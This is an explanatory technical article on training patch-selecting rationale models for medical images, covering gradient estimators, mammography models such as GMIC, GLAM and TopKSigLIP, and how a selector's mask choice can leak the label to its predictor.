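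Whole images are harder because all the patches share one loss. If a mask that includes the tumour and a patch of empty background gets a low loss, both patches become more likely to be selected next time, and only many further draws can show which one helped. The formula in the 2016 paper has no baseline to reduce this noise. Later score-function methods with better noise reduction are still competitive. In tests by Maddison and colleagues on images of handwritten characters, one such method did better in models with linear layers and generally worse in models with non-linear ones.

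### Soft masks

The alternative that Maddison and colleagues tested is their own, the *Concrete* relaxation, also known as Gumbel-softmax. It replaces the keep-or-drop draw with a number s between 0 and 1:

s = σ((a + log u − log(1 − u)) / T)

Here a is the patch's score, log(p/(1 − p)), and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and T is a setting called the temperature. For the patch with p = 0.6, a is 0.41. If u is 0.3, s is 0.29 at T = 0.5 and 0.01 at T = 0.1. At any temperature, s exceeds one half with probability 0.6, so rounding s gives back the original random draw.

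All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector. For a fixed u, s changes smoothly with a, so the gradient can pass from the predictor through the mask to the selector. Each patch gets its own gradient instead of a share of one overall loss, which keeps the variance low. However, the gradient is biased because it is correct for a model with soft masks, while the goal is a model with hard ones. A lower temperature makes the soft masks closer to hard ones, but s then barely responds to a in most draws and changes abruptly in a few, so the variance rises.

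A soft mask also has the weakness of COMET's dimmed pixels, because a patch multiplied by 0.29 looks dropped but keeps all its detail at lower contrast. The mask values can carry information too, since a number between 0 and 1 can convey much more than a keep-or-drop decision, which conveys at most one bit per patch. Maddison and colleagues found that at high temperatures their networks came to rely on in-between values and did worse once these were rounded. They recommend starting at a temperature of around two thirds.

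Some methods blend the patches themselves. *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition* (2021) describes one that adds random noise to the scores many times, picks the top patches each time and averages the results. Early in training, when the scores don't yet clearly favor any patches, each "selected" patch resembles a weighted average of all the patches in the image, so every patch contributes to the gradient. However, *No More Sliding Window* (2025), a paper on outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans, argues that blending damages fine detail. Such damage would matter when looking for microcalcifications.

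### Exact selection with a straight-through gradient

A *straight-through* gradient combines a hard mask with a soft derivative. The selector keeps exactly the K patches with the highest scores, so that m_i is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Training then uses

m̃_i = m_i + σ(a_i) − stopgrad(σ(a_i))

where stopgrad marks a term that counts as a constant in the gradient calculation. The two σ terms cancel, so the predictor receives K intact patches and nothing else. In the gradient calculation only the first σ term counts, and the selector's scores change as though the mask had been soft.

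This method is also biased, as the single-patch example shows. Suppose multiplying the patch by m gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.5(1 − m)², which matches the known losses at m = 1 and m = 0. The slope of this curve is 0 at m = 1 and −1 at m = 0. If the selector draws its hard decision at random as before, the straight-through estimate averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 instead of −0.5, and averaging more draws does not correct the error. The slopes are also unreliable because they describe how the predictor would respond to a slightly dimmed patch, which never appears in training.

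The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *No More Sliding Window* reports a very large bias early in training. In *SIMPLE*, Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022) left the plain straight-through method out of their experiments on beer reviews because earlier work had found that it did poorly there. Yet the method clearly beat a Concrete mask in FOCI, a selector for pathology slides that Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Compact Rationales Free?* The classifier needed an average of 3.2 image tiles to become confident with the straight-through method, compared with 8.0 with the Concrete mask.

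Ahmed and colleagues also measured bias and variance directly on the problem of choosing 5 items out of 10, which has only 252 possible selections, few enough to compute the true gradient. The score-function method had no bias but high variance, while a relaxed method had some of both. Their own method, SIMPLE, draws an exact selection of K items and takes the gradient through each item's exact probability of being selected. It had less bias and less variance than the other approximate methods. On beer reviews, with ten words selected to predict the appearance rating, SIMPLE and the relaxed method had nearly equal prediction errors, but 67% of SIMPLE's words matched the human annotations, compared with 53% for the relaxed method. The results varied by about seven points between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the training method can apparently affect which evidence a selector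 picks even when prediction error hardly changes.

### Setting the area

Penalizing each selected region, as in the 2016 loss, allows a larger rationale for extensive disease than for a single small finding. But experimenters don't know in advance how much area the model will select under a given penalty, so they have to try several penalties.

Top-K selection fixes the number of patches, which makes methods easy to compare, but a healthy mammogram then gets as many highlighted patches as one with cancer. In *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography*, Jeon, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TopKSigLIP, to select 15 of 256 overlapping patches, about 10% of the image. Selecting 30 or 45 patches at test time hardly affected its AUC for cancer, which was 85.0% with 15 patches, 85.4% with 30 and 85.2% with 45. The number of patches is therefore a design choice and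 a poor measure of how much evidence an image contains.

The third option is a threshold, as in P2P. Vandenhirtz and Vogt found that one fixed threshold for all images gave lower accuracy than P2P's certainty rule. A strict threshold improved localization, though, meaning that the selected regions were more often on the object. They also phased in the area penalty to avoid degenerate solutions. One such solution is probably an empty mask, which gives the lowest loss until the predictor can use any region.

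### Training together or adding a selector later

When the two networks train together from the start, as in 2016, early mistakes in one affect what the other learns. If the selector mostly picks background at first, the predictor learns to use it, and the predictor's errors then do little to shift the selector towards other regions. Joint training also allows the selector to encode the answer in its choice of regions, which REAL-X is designed to prevent.

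One can instead freeze a trained classifier and train only a selector for it, which leaves the classifier's accuracy on complete images unchanged. But this gives up the main advantage of rationale extraction, because the classifier still bases its prediction on the whole image. The selected region becomes an explanation added afterwards, like a saliency map, although one can test whether the region alone is sufficient for the prediction. A frozen predictor also can't adapt to the fragments the selector chooses. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suspect this is why REAL-X, whose frozen predictor had trained on random masks, reached only 84.0% accuracy on COCO-10, compared with 89.5% for P2P.

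### ReaMIL: selecting tiles on pathology slides

*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) first trains an ordinary classifier, then attaches a selector and continues training both. Each image is a microscope scan of a tissue slide, divided into thousands of tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. A frozen network converts each tile into 1,536 numbers, and the classifier combines the numbers from all the tiles into one prediction for the slide. The only labels are for whole slides, such as the type of cancer.

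The selector gives each tile a Concrete value z between 0 and 1. The classifier then processes three versions of the slide: the full one, a "keep" version with each tile's numbers multiplied by z, and a "drop" version with them multiplied by 1 − z. The loss has five parts:

- **Classification:** the usual error on the full slide.
- **Sufficiency:** the same error on the keep version, plus max(τ − p_keep, 0), where p_keep is the probability of the true class. With τ = 0.9, a probability of 0.75 adds 0.15.
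- **Exclusion:** max(p_drop − β, 0), which penalizes the drop version if it still gives the true class a probability above β.
- **Contiguity:** the average squared distance of the selected tiles from their common centre.
- **Budget:** the average of z over all tiles.

Unlike the boundary penalty for patches, the contiguity term would heavily penalise two compact tumours at opposite ends of a slide.

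To measure how much evidence the model needs, Jung and colleagues rank the tiles by the selector's score and reveal them one by one. The *minimal sufficient K* (MSK) is the number of tiles at which the probability of the true class first reaches 90%. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation for MSK.

| Task | AUC, original classifier | AUC, ReaMIL | MSK |
|---|---|---|---|
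| Breast cancer: invasive ductal or other | 0.897 | 0.904 | 16.0 ± 11.8 |
| Lung cancer: adenocarcinoma or squamous | 0.969 | 0.983 | 8.2 ± 2.1 |
| Prostate cancer: clinically significant or not | 0.985 | 0.989 | 7.2 ± 3.6 |

Adding the selector did not lower the AUC. The small gains may come from the additional training, since there was no control in which the original classifier trained for longer. For lung cancer, 8.2 tiles are about 0.14% of the roughly 6,000 on an average slide, but ordinary classifiers may not need many more. In the FOCI experiments, Jung and colleagues took a similar classifier without a trained selector, ranked the tiles by a simple score computed from its internal features, and got an MSK of 7.3 on slides from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. MSK is also undefined for slides on which the model never reaches 90%, so a low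 average can leave out difficult cases.

On the lung slides, removing the sufficiency, exclusion or contiguity loss made the selector keep 85% to 92% of the tiles, compared with 0.2% for the full model. The AUC stayed between 0.981 and 0.985 throughout, so one could not tell from it that the selection had failed.

With the full loss, the drop version gave the true class an average probability of 0.000. Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selected tiles capture the diagnostic signal, but the figure is too low to show that. The two classes are roughly equally common, so if the remaining input carried no information about the class, the true class would get an average probability of about 0.5. To be confidently wrong almost every time, the classifier must still be detecting the cancer type from the remaining tiles or the mask values and predicting the opposite. The exclusion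 loss permits this because any probability below β counts as success. The slides probably still held plenty of evidence, since 32 random tiles gave an AUC of 0.969 on the same task in the FOCI experiments, compared with 0.974 for the full set.

It is also unclear how reliably joint training preserves accuracy. In a pilot run for FOCI, joint training lowered the AUC by more than 15 points within two epochs, so FOCI's selector works with a frozen classifier.

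### When the finding is small

Image-level labels train a selector better when the evidence is widespread, since almost any selection of tiles from a large tumour contains some of it. On a mammogram, the selector's first choices will usually miss the lesion. In TopKSigLIP's grid, a small lesion in one view lies in about four overlapping patches, and a random choice of 15 includes at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Otherwise, the predictor receives patches labelled "cancer" that don't show any.

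Jeon and colleagues guided the selector with radiologists' boxes, which they had for about 4% of the examinations. Without the boxes, the AUC for cancer fell from 85.0% to 78.8%, and average precision for locating findings fell from 14.7% to 8.9%. The AUC for breast density, which is visible almost anywhere in the breast, barely changed. A network that processed the entire image at the same resolution reached an AUC of 86.5% for cancer without any boxes, so the image-level labels were enough to learn the task but not to train this selector well.

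## Selecting patches in full-resolution mammograms

Before TopKSigLIP, Shen and colleagues at New York University (NYU) developed GMIC, the "globally-aware multiple instance classifier". They could train it with image-level labels alone, without radiologists' boxes, because its selector is itself trained as a cancer classifier. Researchers still compare new patch-selecting models with GMIC.

### Small lesions, large images

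The smallest lesions on a mammogram measure only about 10 × 10 pixels at the full size of 3,518 × 2,800, according to *Mammo-Clustering* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At the 224 pixels that P2P uses, these lesions would be less than one pixel wide. Even milder shrinking blurs microcalcifications and the margins of masses.

Shrinking a mammogram impairs the detection of larger findings much less. Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 kinds of detector to draw boxes around masses, each at six image sizes. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps enough with a radiologist's box. When image size increased from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels, the median score rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest third of masses, but by only 0.007 for medium-sized masses and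 0.032 for large ones.

Training on full-resolution mammograms takes a lot of memory because the network stores intermediate results for every part of the image. Shen and colleagues found that ResNet-34, a standard network of moderate size, needed about 13 GB for a single examination of four images, and no larger network of the same family fit on their graphics card. In 2026, Jeon and colleagues used a 96 GB card to train on 32 images at a time. This took 77 GB at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but they ran out of memory at 1,536 × 1,536.

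GMIC uses a small network to process the whole image at full resolution and find suspicious regions, then a second, larger network to examine only those regions. With the smallest version of the second network, GMIC needs 3 GB per examination.

### From the whole image to six patches

The first network, ResNet-22, has a quarter of the usual number of filters in each layer to save memory. GMIC uses this network's output to compute two maps of 46 × 30 cells, one for benign and one for malignant findings. Each cell corresponds to a square of 64 × 64 pixels and has a value between 0 and 1.

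To compare each map with an image-level label, GMIC pools the map into a single prediction by averaging the highest t% of its values. When t is 3%, it averages about 41 of the 1,380 cells.

Suppose a tumour raises 16 cells to 0.9 and all the others are at zero. Averaging the whole map would give 0.01, which almost hides the tumour. Taking only the highest value would give 0.9, but only one cell would receive a gradient, which makes learning slow and unstable. Averaging the top 3% of cells gives 0.35, and all 16 tumour cells receive a gradient.

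GMIC rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. It then finds the block of 4 × 4 cells with the largest sum, cuts the matching patch of 256 × 256 pixels out of the original image, and sets those cells to zero so that the next patch will lie mostly elsewhere. It repeats this until it has six patches, which cover at most 7% of the image. It also selects six patches from a healthy breast, because the rescaling sets every map's maximum to 1.

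GMIC does not need the approximate gradients that other selectors use for such hard choices, because its map is trained through the map's own prediction. However, the map is therefore trained to mark regions that help a small network classify the image, and the larger network that processes the patches might have benefited from different patches.

**Weighing and fusing.** The second network, for example a ResNet-18, converts each patch k into a list of 512 numbers, h_k. An attention step gives the patches weights α_k that add up to 1, and combines the lists:

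z = α_1·h_1 + … + α_6·h_6

GMIC makes one prediction from z alone. It makes the final prediction from z and features of the whole image, which it computes by taking the maximum value of each of the first network's output channels.

### The loss and its sparsity term

GMIC therefore makes three predictions for each type of finding: one from the map, one from the patches and one from the fusion of both. Training minimizes the errors of all three, plus a penalty:

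loss = Σ_c [ E(map) + E(patches) + E(fusion) + β · Σ_ij A_ij ]

Here c stands for benign or malignant, A_ij is the value of a map cell, and E is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.9, E is 0.105.

The last term is the sparsity penalty. Shen and colleagues tried values of β between about 0.000003 and 0.0003. With β = 0.0001, the map of the tumour with 16 cells at 0.9 adds 0.0014 to the loss, while a map with every cell at 0.5 adds 0.069. The penalty mostly discourages maps that are moderately bright everywhere. It plays the same role as the penalty on selected words in the 2016 loss, but it does not affect how much of the image the second network receives, which is always six patches.

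### Data and results

The NYU dataset contains 229,426 screening examinations of 141,472 patients, with about a million images. A breast counts as having a malignant or benign finding if a biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram confirmed one. Of the 458,852 breasts, 985 (0.21%) had malignant findings and about 1.2% had benign ones. Because findings were so rare, each training epoch used every examination with a finding and an equal number of randomly chosen examinations without one.

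On 14,148 test examinations, the version with ResNet-18 achieved an average AUC of 0.913 across five trained models for identifying breasts with malignant findings. Averaging the five models' predictions raised the AUC to 0.930. However, each model has its own map and selects its own patches, so the ensemble's prediction has no single set of six patches.

An ordinary ResNet-34 reached an AUC of only 0.736. Shen and colleagues raised this to 0.889 by replacing the network's last layer with a map and the same top-t% pooling, so most of GMIC's advantage over the ordinary network may come from the pooling rather than the patches. Faster R-CNN, a detector trained with outlines of the lesions, reached 0.908.

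In a comparison on 720 examinations, GMIC's AUC was 0.891, while 14 human readers, mostly experienced radiologists, averaged 0.778. The readers did not have the patients' earlier images, which they would normally consult. Combining the readers' judgments improved their results. Their majority vote found 76.8% of the cancers and correctly cleared 94.6% of the other breasts, while GMIC cleared 83.6% at the same detection rate.

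To measure localization, radiologists outlined the biopsied lesions that were visible on the mammograms, and Shen and colleagues compared the outlines with the maps using the *Dice* score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (highlighted area + outlined area)

The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. GMIC's best model for localization averaged 0.325 for malignant lesions and 0.240 for benign ones. If the highlighted and outlined regions are equally large, a score of 0.325 means that about a third of each region overlaps the other.

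The score is low partly because the map is coarse. It also depends heavily on size. A 256-pixel patch that contained the whole of a 50-pixel cancer would have a Dice score of 0.07, although it would give the second network everything it needed. The Dice scores therefore describe GMIC's maps and don't measure how often its patches include the lesion.

The model with the best localization had an AUC of 0.886, below the 0.913 of the models chosen for classification. The best pooling setting also differs between localization and classification. The table gives results for malignant lesions, averaged over five models for each setting.

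| Cells that GMIC averages | AUC | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest one only | 0.890 | 0.127 |
| Top 2% | 0.916 | 0.203 |
| Top 3% | 0.913 | 0.228 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.156 |
| Top 20% | 0.907 | 0.126 |
| All | 0.903 | 0.065 |

Moving from the top 3% of cells to all cells reduces the AUC by 0.010, which is within the variation between models, but reduces the Dice score by more than two thirds.

### What prediction from the patches alone costs

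GMIC's final prediction uses features of the whole image as well as the six patches, so the patches are not a rationale in the sense of the 2016 paper. A radiologist who looks at the patches sees only part of what went into the prediction, and that part may not have been decisive.

But GMIC contains a model that comes much closer. The patch prediction uses z alone, and the second network receives neither the rest of the image nor the positions of the patches. Shen and colleagues measured how well each of the predictions does on its own:

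| Basis of the prediction | AUC, malignant | AUC, benign |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the whole image | 0.892 | 0.776 |
| Six patches | 0.897 | 0.778 |
| Average of both predictions | 0.905 | 0.785 |
| Fusion | 0.913 | 0.791 |

Predicting from the patches alone lowers the AUC for malignant findings by 0.016, which means the chance of ranking a healthy breast above one with cancer rises from 8.7% to 10.3%. That is a modest loss in exchange for knowing exactly which pixels the predictor received, although it might be too large for screening, where a small difference affects many women. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, since some findings depend on the breast as a whole.

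The choice of patches matters a great deal. When Shen and colleagues trained a version with randomly placed patches, the AUC of the patch prediction fell from 0.898 to 0.629. In the FOCI experiments on lung cancer slides, by contrast, 32 random tiles were nearly as good as the full set. Evidence of cancer is evidently much more concentrated in the mammograms than in those slides. The drop to 0.629 somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the second network in that version also trained mostly on patches that were labeled "malignant" but showed healthy tissue.

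Accuracy stopped improving after about three patches, so fewer than six would be enough. The attention weights contribute less than the search does, since giving all six patches equal weight lowered the AUC only to 0.874.

These results support sufficiency, at least roughly, but they do not test exclusion. That would require covering the regions the patches come from and running the model again. The map's AUC of 0.892 does not show how well GMIC would predict without those regions, because the first network processes the entire image.

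### Examined patches and patches that matter

GMIC crops six patches from the mammogram and processes them in more detail than the rest of the image. A prediction rests on a patch only if the patch's content affects the prediction. The predictor in a rationale model receives only the selected parts of the input, so it has no other information to use. If a model has a second route from the image to the prediction, a patch can be processed in detail and still have almost no influence.

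The attention weights do not measure how much each patch affects the prediction. A patch with a weight of 0.8 dominates z, but z may have little influence if the fusion layer depends mostly on the whole-image features.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that GMIC uses information from outside the suspicious regions. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 examinations. The researchers then blurred these regions, everything outside them, or the whole image, and measured how well GMIC still separated malignant cases from the others.

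For masses and other soft-tissue lesions, blurring outside the regions did about as much damage as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside them did less. For microcalcifications, mild blurring inside the regions had about the same effect as blurring the whole image, as one would hope. With stronger blurring, blurring outside the regions also had an effect.

Radiologists marked the regions, and some of GMIC's own patches may have lain outside them. GMIC had also never trained on blurred images. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on such images, the damage from blurring nearly disappeared for soft-tissue lesions. Much of the original effect therefore came from unfamiliar input. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that GMIC's prediction comes from the region a radiologist would point to.

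### GLAM: finer maps inside the patches

A year after GMIC, the same group published GLAM ("global-local activation maps"), which aims at more precise outlines, in *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). GLAM searches for patches as GMIC does, but its second network produces a detailed map of each patch, with one value for every 4 × 4 pixels instead of every 64 × 64. GLAM then places this map back on the image at the patch's location and averages it with the coarse map.

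In the first stage of training, the first network trains alone. It then stays fixed while the second network trains on the patches the first one picks, and finally both train together. The second network therefore never trains on the random patches an untrained first network would pick. GLAM uses six patches per image during training but only one after training, because additional patches led to more false alarms.

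The table compares GLAM with GMIC and with class activation mapping (CAM), an older method for deriving a map from an ordinary classifier. The U-Net network was trained on the radiologists' outlines. Each model in the table was the best of its kind at localization, not at classification.

| Method | Dice, malignant | Dice, benign | AUC, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.894 |
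| GMIC | 0.325 | 0.240 | 0.886 |
| GLAM | 0.390 | 0.335 | 0.882 |
| U-Net, trained with outlines | 0.504 | 0.412 | – |

GLAM closes more than a third of the gap in Dice score between GMIC and U-Net for malignant lesions without training on outlines. The three methods that learn from image-level labels rank in reverse order by AUC compared with Dice score, though the differences in AUC are small.

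GLAM's patch is a weaker rationale than GMIC's. Liu and colleagues take the class prediction from the first network because it was the most accurate, so the detailed map is not used in the prediction. The second network, which produces that map, affects the prediction only through joint training. A sharp outline around a tumour is therefore misleading if read as a more exact account of the model's reasons than a blurry one.

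The GLAM paper also reports that, in validation images, the first three patches contained no lesion in 6 of 75 cases with malignant lesions (8%) and 40 of 300 cases with benign lesions (13%). The detailed map is useless in such cases, which is why GLAM averages it with the coarse one.

### Patch selection in 2025 and 2026

GMIC and GLAM are now mainly of historical interest, but their design is still used. *Mammo-Clustering* also uses a map of the whole image to pick patches, taking four of 224 × 224 pixels from each of the four views. It adds a third source of information by cropping the same regions from the first network's features, which gives each patch some of its context.

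Yang and colleagues tested *Mammo-Clustering* on VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset of 5,000 examinations from Vietnam in which the labels come from radiologists' assessments instead of biopsies. Its AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.793 for a GMIC trained on the same data. It reached 0.783 with only the whole-image features, so the patches and their context added 0.045. Three models that use patches without any view of the whole image had AUCs of only 0.605 to 0.631. However, such models did about as well as ordinary whole-image networks on an older and more balanced dataset, so the rarity of positive cases in VinDr-Mammo may partly explain their low scores.

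*Mammo-Clustering*'s patches missed 29% of the suspicious lesions, and GMIC's missed 43%. When a model is right about an image whose lesion its patches missed, its prediction must rest on the whole-image features or on other tissue. Showing those patches to a radiologist as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

Of the recent models, TopKSigLIP comes closest to a rationale. Its selector receives the whole image at only a third of the resolution, and the model then represents the image by the plain average of the selected patches' features, without adding any from the whole image. However, the published formula builds each selected patch as a weighted sum of all 256 candidates, so the rest of the image is fully excluded only if the weights are exactly 0 or 1.

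TopKSigLIP's highest-scoring point lay inside a box drawn by a radiologist in 42% of cases on EMBED, a dataset from Emory University, and in 62% on VinDr-Mammo. MaMA, a whole-image model, reached at most 11% in the same test, using heat maps computed after prediction. However, MaMA with a simple classifier trained on its features predicted cancer on EMBED slightly better than TopKSigLIP with 15 patches (86.0% against 85.5%).

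*MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to select regions. The agent assesses all four views, receives a list of candidate regions from a detector, and chooses which ones to enlarge. It zooms in about once per examination, then writes a report. A separate formula combines three scores from image models with the agent's BI-RADS category to compute the risk score.

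With zooming, MammoSeek's AUC was 0.824 on EMBED and 0.818 on VinDr-Mammo. Without it, the AUC was 0.822 and 0.823, so the regions that the agent examines have almost no effect on how the system ranks patients. But on VinDr-Mammo, zooming raised the share of suspicious breasts that the system both recalled and located correctly from 32% to 43%, and the accuracy score for its reports from 0.11 to 0.38. An enlarged region can therefore be a basis for the description in the report while contributing almost nothing to the risk score.

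### How selection compares with using the whole image

Patch selection no longer has a clear advantage in accuracy. GMIC outperformed the whole-image networks of 2020. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, however, a whole-image network predicted cancer slightly better than TopKSigLIP, although it needed several graphics cards to train. For finding masses, the best whole-image detector trained by Buyukdemirci and Saritas scored 0.709 on VinDr-Mammo, compared with 0.671 for an earlier patch-based method. A single graphics card was enough, and the median processing time at the highest resolution was 0.11 seconds per image. But these detectors needed bounding boxes for training, and the test did not cover microcalcifications or images without masses.

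Full resolution may not always be necessary either. In *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark with mammograms from several manufacturers, the best model reached an AUC of 93.5% from two views of only 512 × 512 pixels.

AUCs from different datasets are hard to compare, and a high one may not carry over to another hospital. Ding and colleagues tested an earlier NYU classifier that had reached 0.886 on the university's own data, and it scored about 0.80 on both datasets. Three general and medical language models that received the images directly scored between 0.49 and 0.63, but these were fairly small open models, so the result doesn't apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

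The best clinical evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. An AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious findings. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with the same specificity and 44% fewer readings, according to Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026). The trial compared two whole screening procedures, so it can't show how much the highlighted regions contributed. A British trial with 700,000 women has begun selecting participants, according to Știrile ProTV's *Regatul Unit lansează un studiu amplu de depistare a cancerului mamar*. It will test whether one radiologist working with AI is as safe and effective as the two who now read every mammogram.

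## How the choice of regions can give away the answer

The predictor in a rationale model receives the kept regions with the rest of the image blacked out, so its prediction can depend on the mask as well as on what those regions show. Suppose a selector processes the whole image, then keeps a patch of healthy tissue from the upper half if it finds a tumour and a patch from the lower half if it doesn't. A predictor that has learned this convention will be right as often as the selector is, without ever receiving a patch that contains a tumour. This is *label leakage*, in which the predictor can infer the answer from the mask, whatever the kept pixels show.

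Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks train together, leakage can be the best possible solution to the usual loss, so it isn't just an occasional accident of training.

### One kept patch is enough

Their argument starts with the case in which the full input determines the label without noise. Let D be the number of features, such as patches, that the selector can choose from, and K the number of classes. If K is no larger than D, the selector can assign a different patch to each class and keep only that patch when it recognizes the class. The predictor can then infer the class from the patch's position alone. This gives the lowest possible prediction error with a penalty for only one patch. Keeping more patches would raise the penalty without lowering the error, so a model that fully minimizes the loss keeps at most one.

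A choice among N options can convey up to log₂ N bits. On the grid of 77 patches, choosing one patch can convey about 6.3 bits. Six patches can be chosen in about 237 million ways, enough for 27.8 bits, while a label of "cancer" or "no cancer" takes only one. A penalty on boundaries doesn't solve the problem. Even if the six patches have to form a 2 × 3 block, upright or on its side, the block can be placed in 104 ways, enough for 6.7 bits.

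Medical labels are noisy, and even a perfect reading of a mammogram leaves some uncertainty. Jethani and colleagues extended the argument to this case by letting each mask stand for a different set of class probabilities. If the mask keeps one patch, the patch's 77 possible positions could encode the risk of cancer in steps of about 1.3 percentage points.

These results describe the optimum, which training may never reach. Jethani and colleagues attribute leakage in practice to the two networks adapting to each other. If the selector happens to keep upper patches slightly more often when there is a cancer, the predictor can lower its error by using patch position. The selector then lowers the loss further by increasing this difference. GMIC largely avoids this because its second network does not receive the patches' positions.

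### Digits classified from a single pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested two well-known methods that train a selector and a predictor together. *L2X* keeps at most a fixed number of features and trains its selector with the Concrete relaxation. *INVASE* selects or rejects each feature separately, with a penalty for each one it keeps, and trains its selector using the score-function method with a baseline.

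The first test used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on full images was 97.8%, and for each method the researchers chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of that figure. L2X reached 96.0% with only one pixel. That pixel often came from the black background, where a three and an eight look the same.

Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator, *EVAL-X*, to test how well the values of the selected pixels alone predict the digit. It is a separate network trained to classify images under random masks, where a coin flip decides whether each pixel is visible. Because these masks are unrelated to the digit, the network can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. After training, it classifies images masked by the method under test.

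The table also includes *REAL-X*, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, and *BASE-X*, a control that uses the same training algorithm but trains its two networks together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels contained almost no usable information. BASE-X encoded some ones and sevens by keeping very few pixels or none. INVASE's decline is harder to interpret. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which looks more like poor training than a code.

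Some of EVAL-X's errors may come from unfamiliar input, because it practically never trains on an image with one visible pixel. The coin flips used in training leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X's reliability on artificial data with 11 features by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's AUCs were at most 0.027 lower than those of the separate networks. This is reassuring, but 11 features are far fewer than 784. The possible errors hardly matter for L2X, since no classifier could recognize a digit from one black pixel. They matter more for the scores of 50.3% and 56.9%.

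Training a new network on the selected regions, as in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), would avoid unfamiliar input, but the masks would still contain the code. The new network could learn the code just as the original predictor did, and might well reach 96% on L2X's single pixels too. The same objection applies to the new networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels.

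### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code by training it only on random masks, as EVAL-X does, while the selector learns to choose features from which this predictor can recover the label. If the selector marked sevens by keeping a certain background pixel, the mark would have no effect, because the predictor would not have learned to link that choice to the label. The training algorithm was otherwise the same for BASE-X and REAL-X, so the gap between them in the table is good evidence that joint training caused the problem.

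REAL-X has a built-in advantage in this comparison. Its selector is trained to score well with a predictor of the same kind as the evaluator, so the two should agree fairly well. Independent human judgment is therefore useful, and Jethani and colleagues obtained some in a second test, on chest X-rays.

The X-rays showed either an enlarged heart or a normal chest, in nearly equal numbers. The researchers used 5,000 for training and 300 for testing, and the selectors chose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. A network given complete images reached 78.0% accuracy. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. With 300 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so neither result with EVAL-X is clearly better than guessing. REAL-X's selections did better under EVAL-X than those of the other methods.

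Doctors recognize an enlarged heart by comparing its greatest width with that of the chest, so a useful selection should include the edges of both. Two radiologists viewed the four methods' selections for 50 test films in random order and ranked them, with ties allowed, by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X, whose regions lay around the margins of the heart, ranked best with an average of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57.

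An average rank of 1.08 means REAL-X came first almost every time. However, ranks only compare the methods with each other, and the radiologists did not try to diagnose patients from the selected regions alone. The task also suited human judges, because the heart is large, always in roughly the same place, and has a well-known sign of disease.

REAL-X did less well in later work. In Vandenhirtz and Vogt's comparison on everyday photographs, it trailed P2P on COCO-10, CIFAR-10 (by four points) and ImageNet-9 (by five), though it was 0.4 points ahead on ImageNet. The suspected cause of the lower scores was its frozen predictor, which cannot adapt to the selector's masks.

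P2P trains both networks together, so some of its lead could come from leakage. But the evenly spaced pixel mask, which cannot leak anything because it is the same for every image, also outperformed REAL-X on all four datasets. Preventing leakage is therefore not the only reason for REAL-X's lower accuracy, and the suggested cause seems plausible.

Small findings create another difficulty. Suppose half of the mammograms in a dataset show a cancer, and each cancer lies in one of the 77 patches, with all positions equally likely. If six random patches show healthy tissue, the probability of cancer falls only from 50% to 48%. A predictor that has learned correctly from random masks will output 48%, even if the selector has processed the other 71 patches and detected no cancer. The selector would need to reveal 69 healthy patches to bring the probability below 10%. REAL-X could thus support a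 prediction of "cancer" with one patch but would need to show most of the image to support a confident prediction of "healthy".

### Evidence that only decides where to look

Joint training has a second flaw, which affects features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Blood levels of troponin indicate heart injury. If the level is abnormal, heart images may be the best guide to the patient's risk of dying, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative.

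A selector can read the troponin level and keep only the relevant image. The predictor then infers the level from the choice of image, so including the troponin value would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues proved that the loss favours leaving such features out. The user would see a heart image but not the blood test result that made it relevant.

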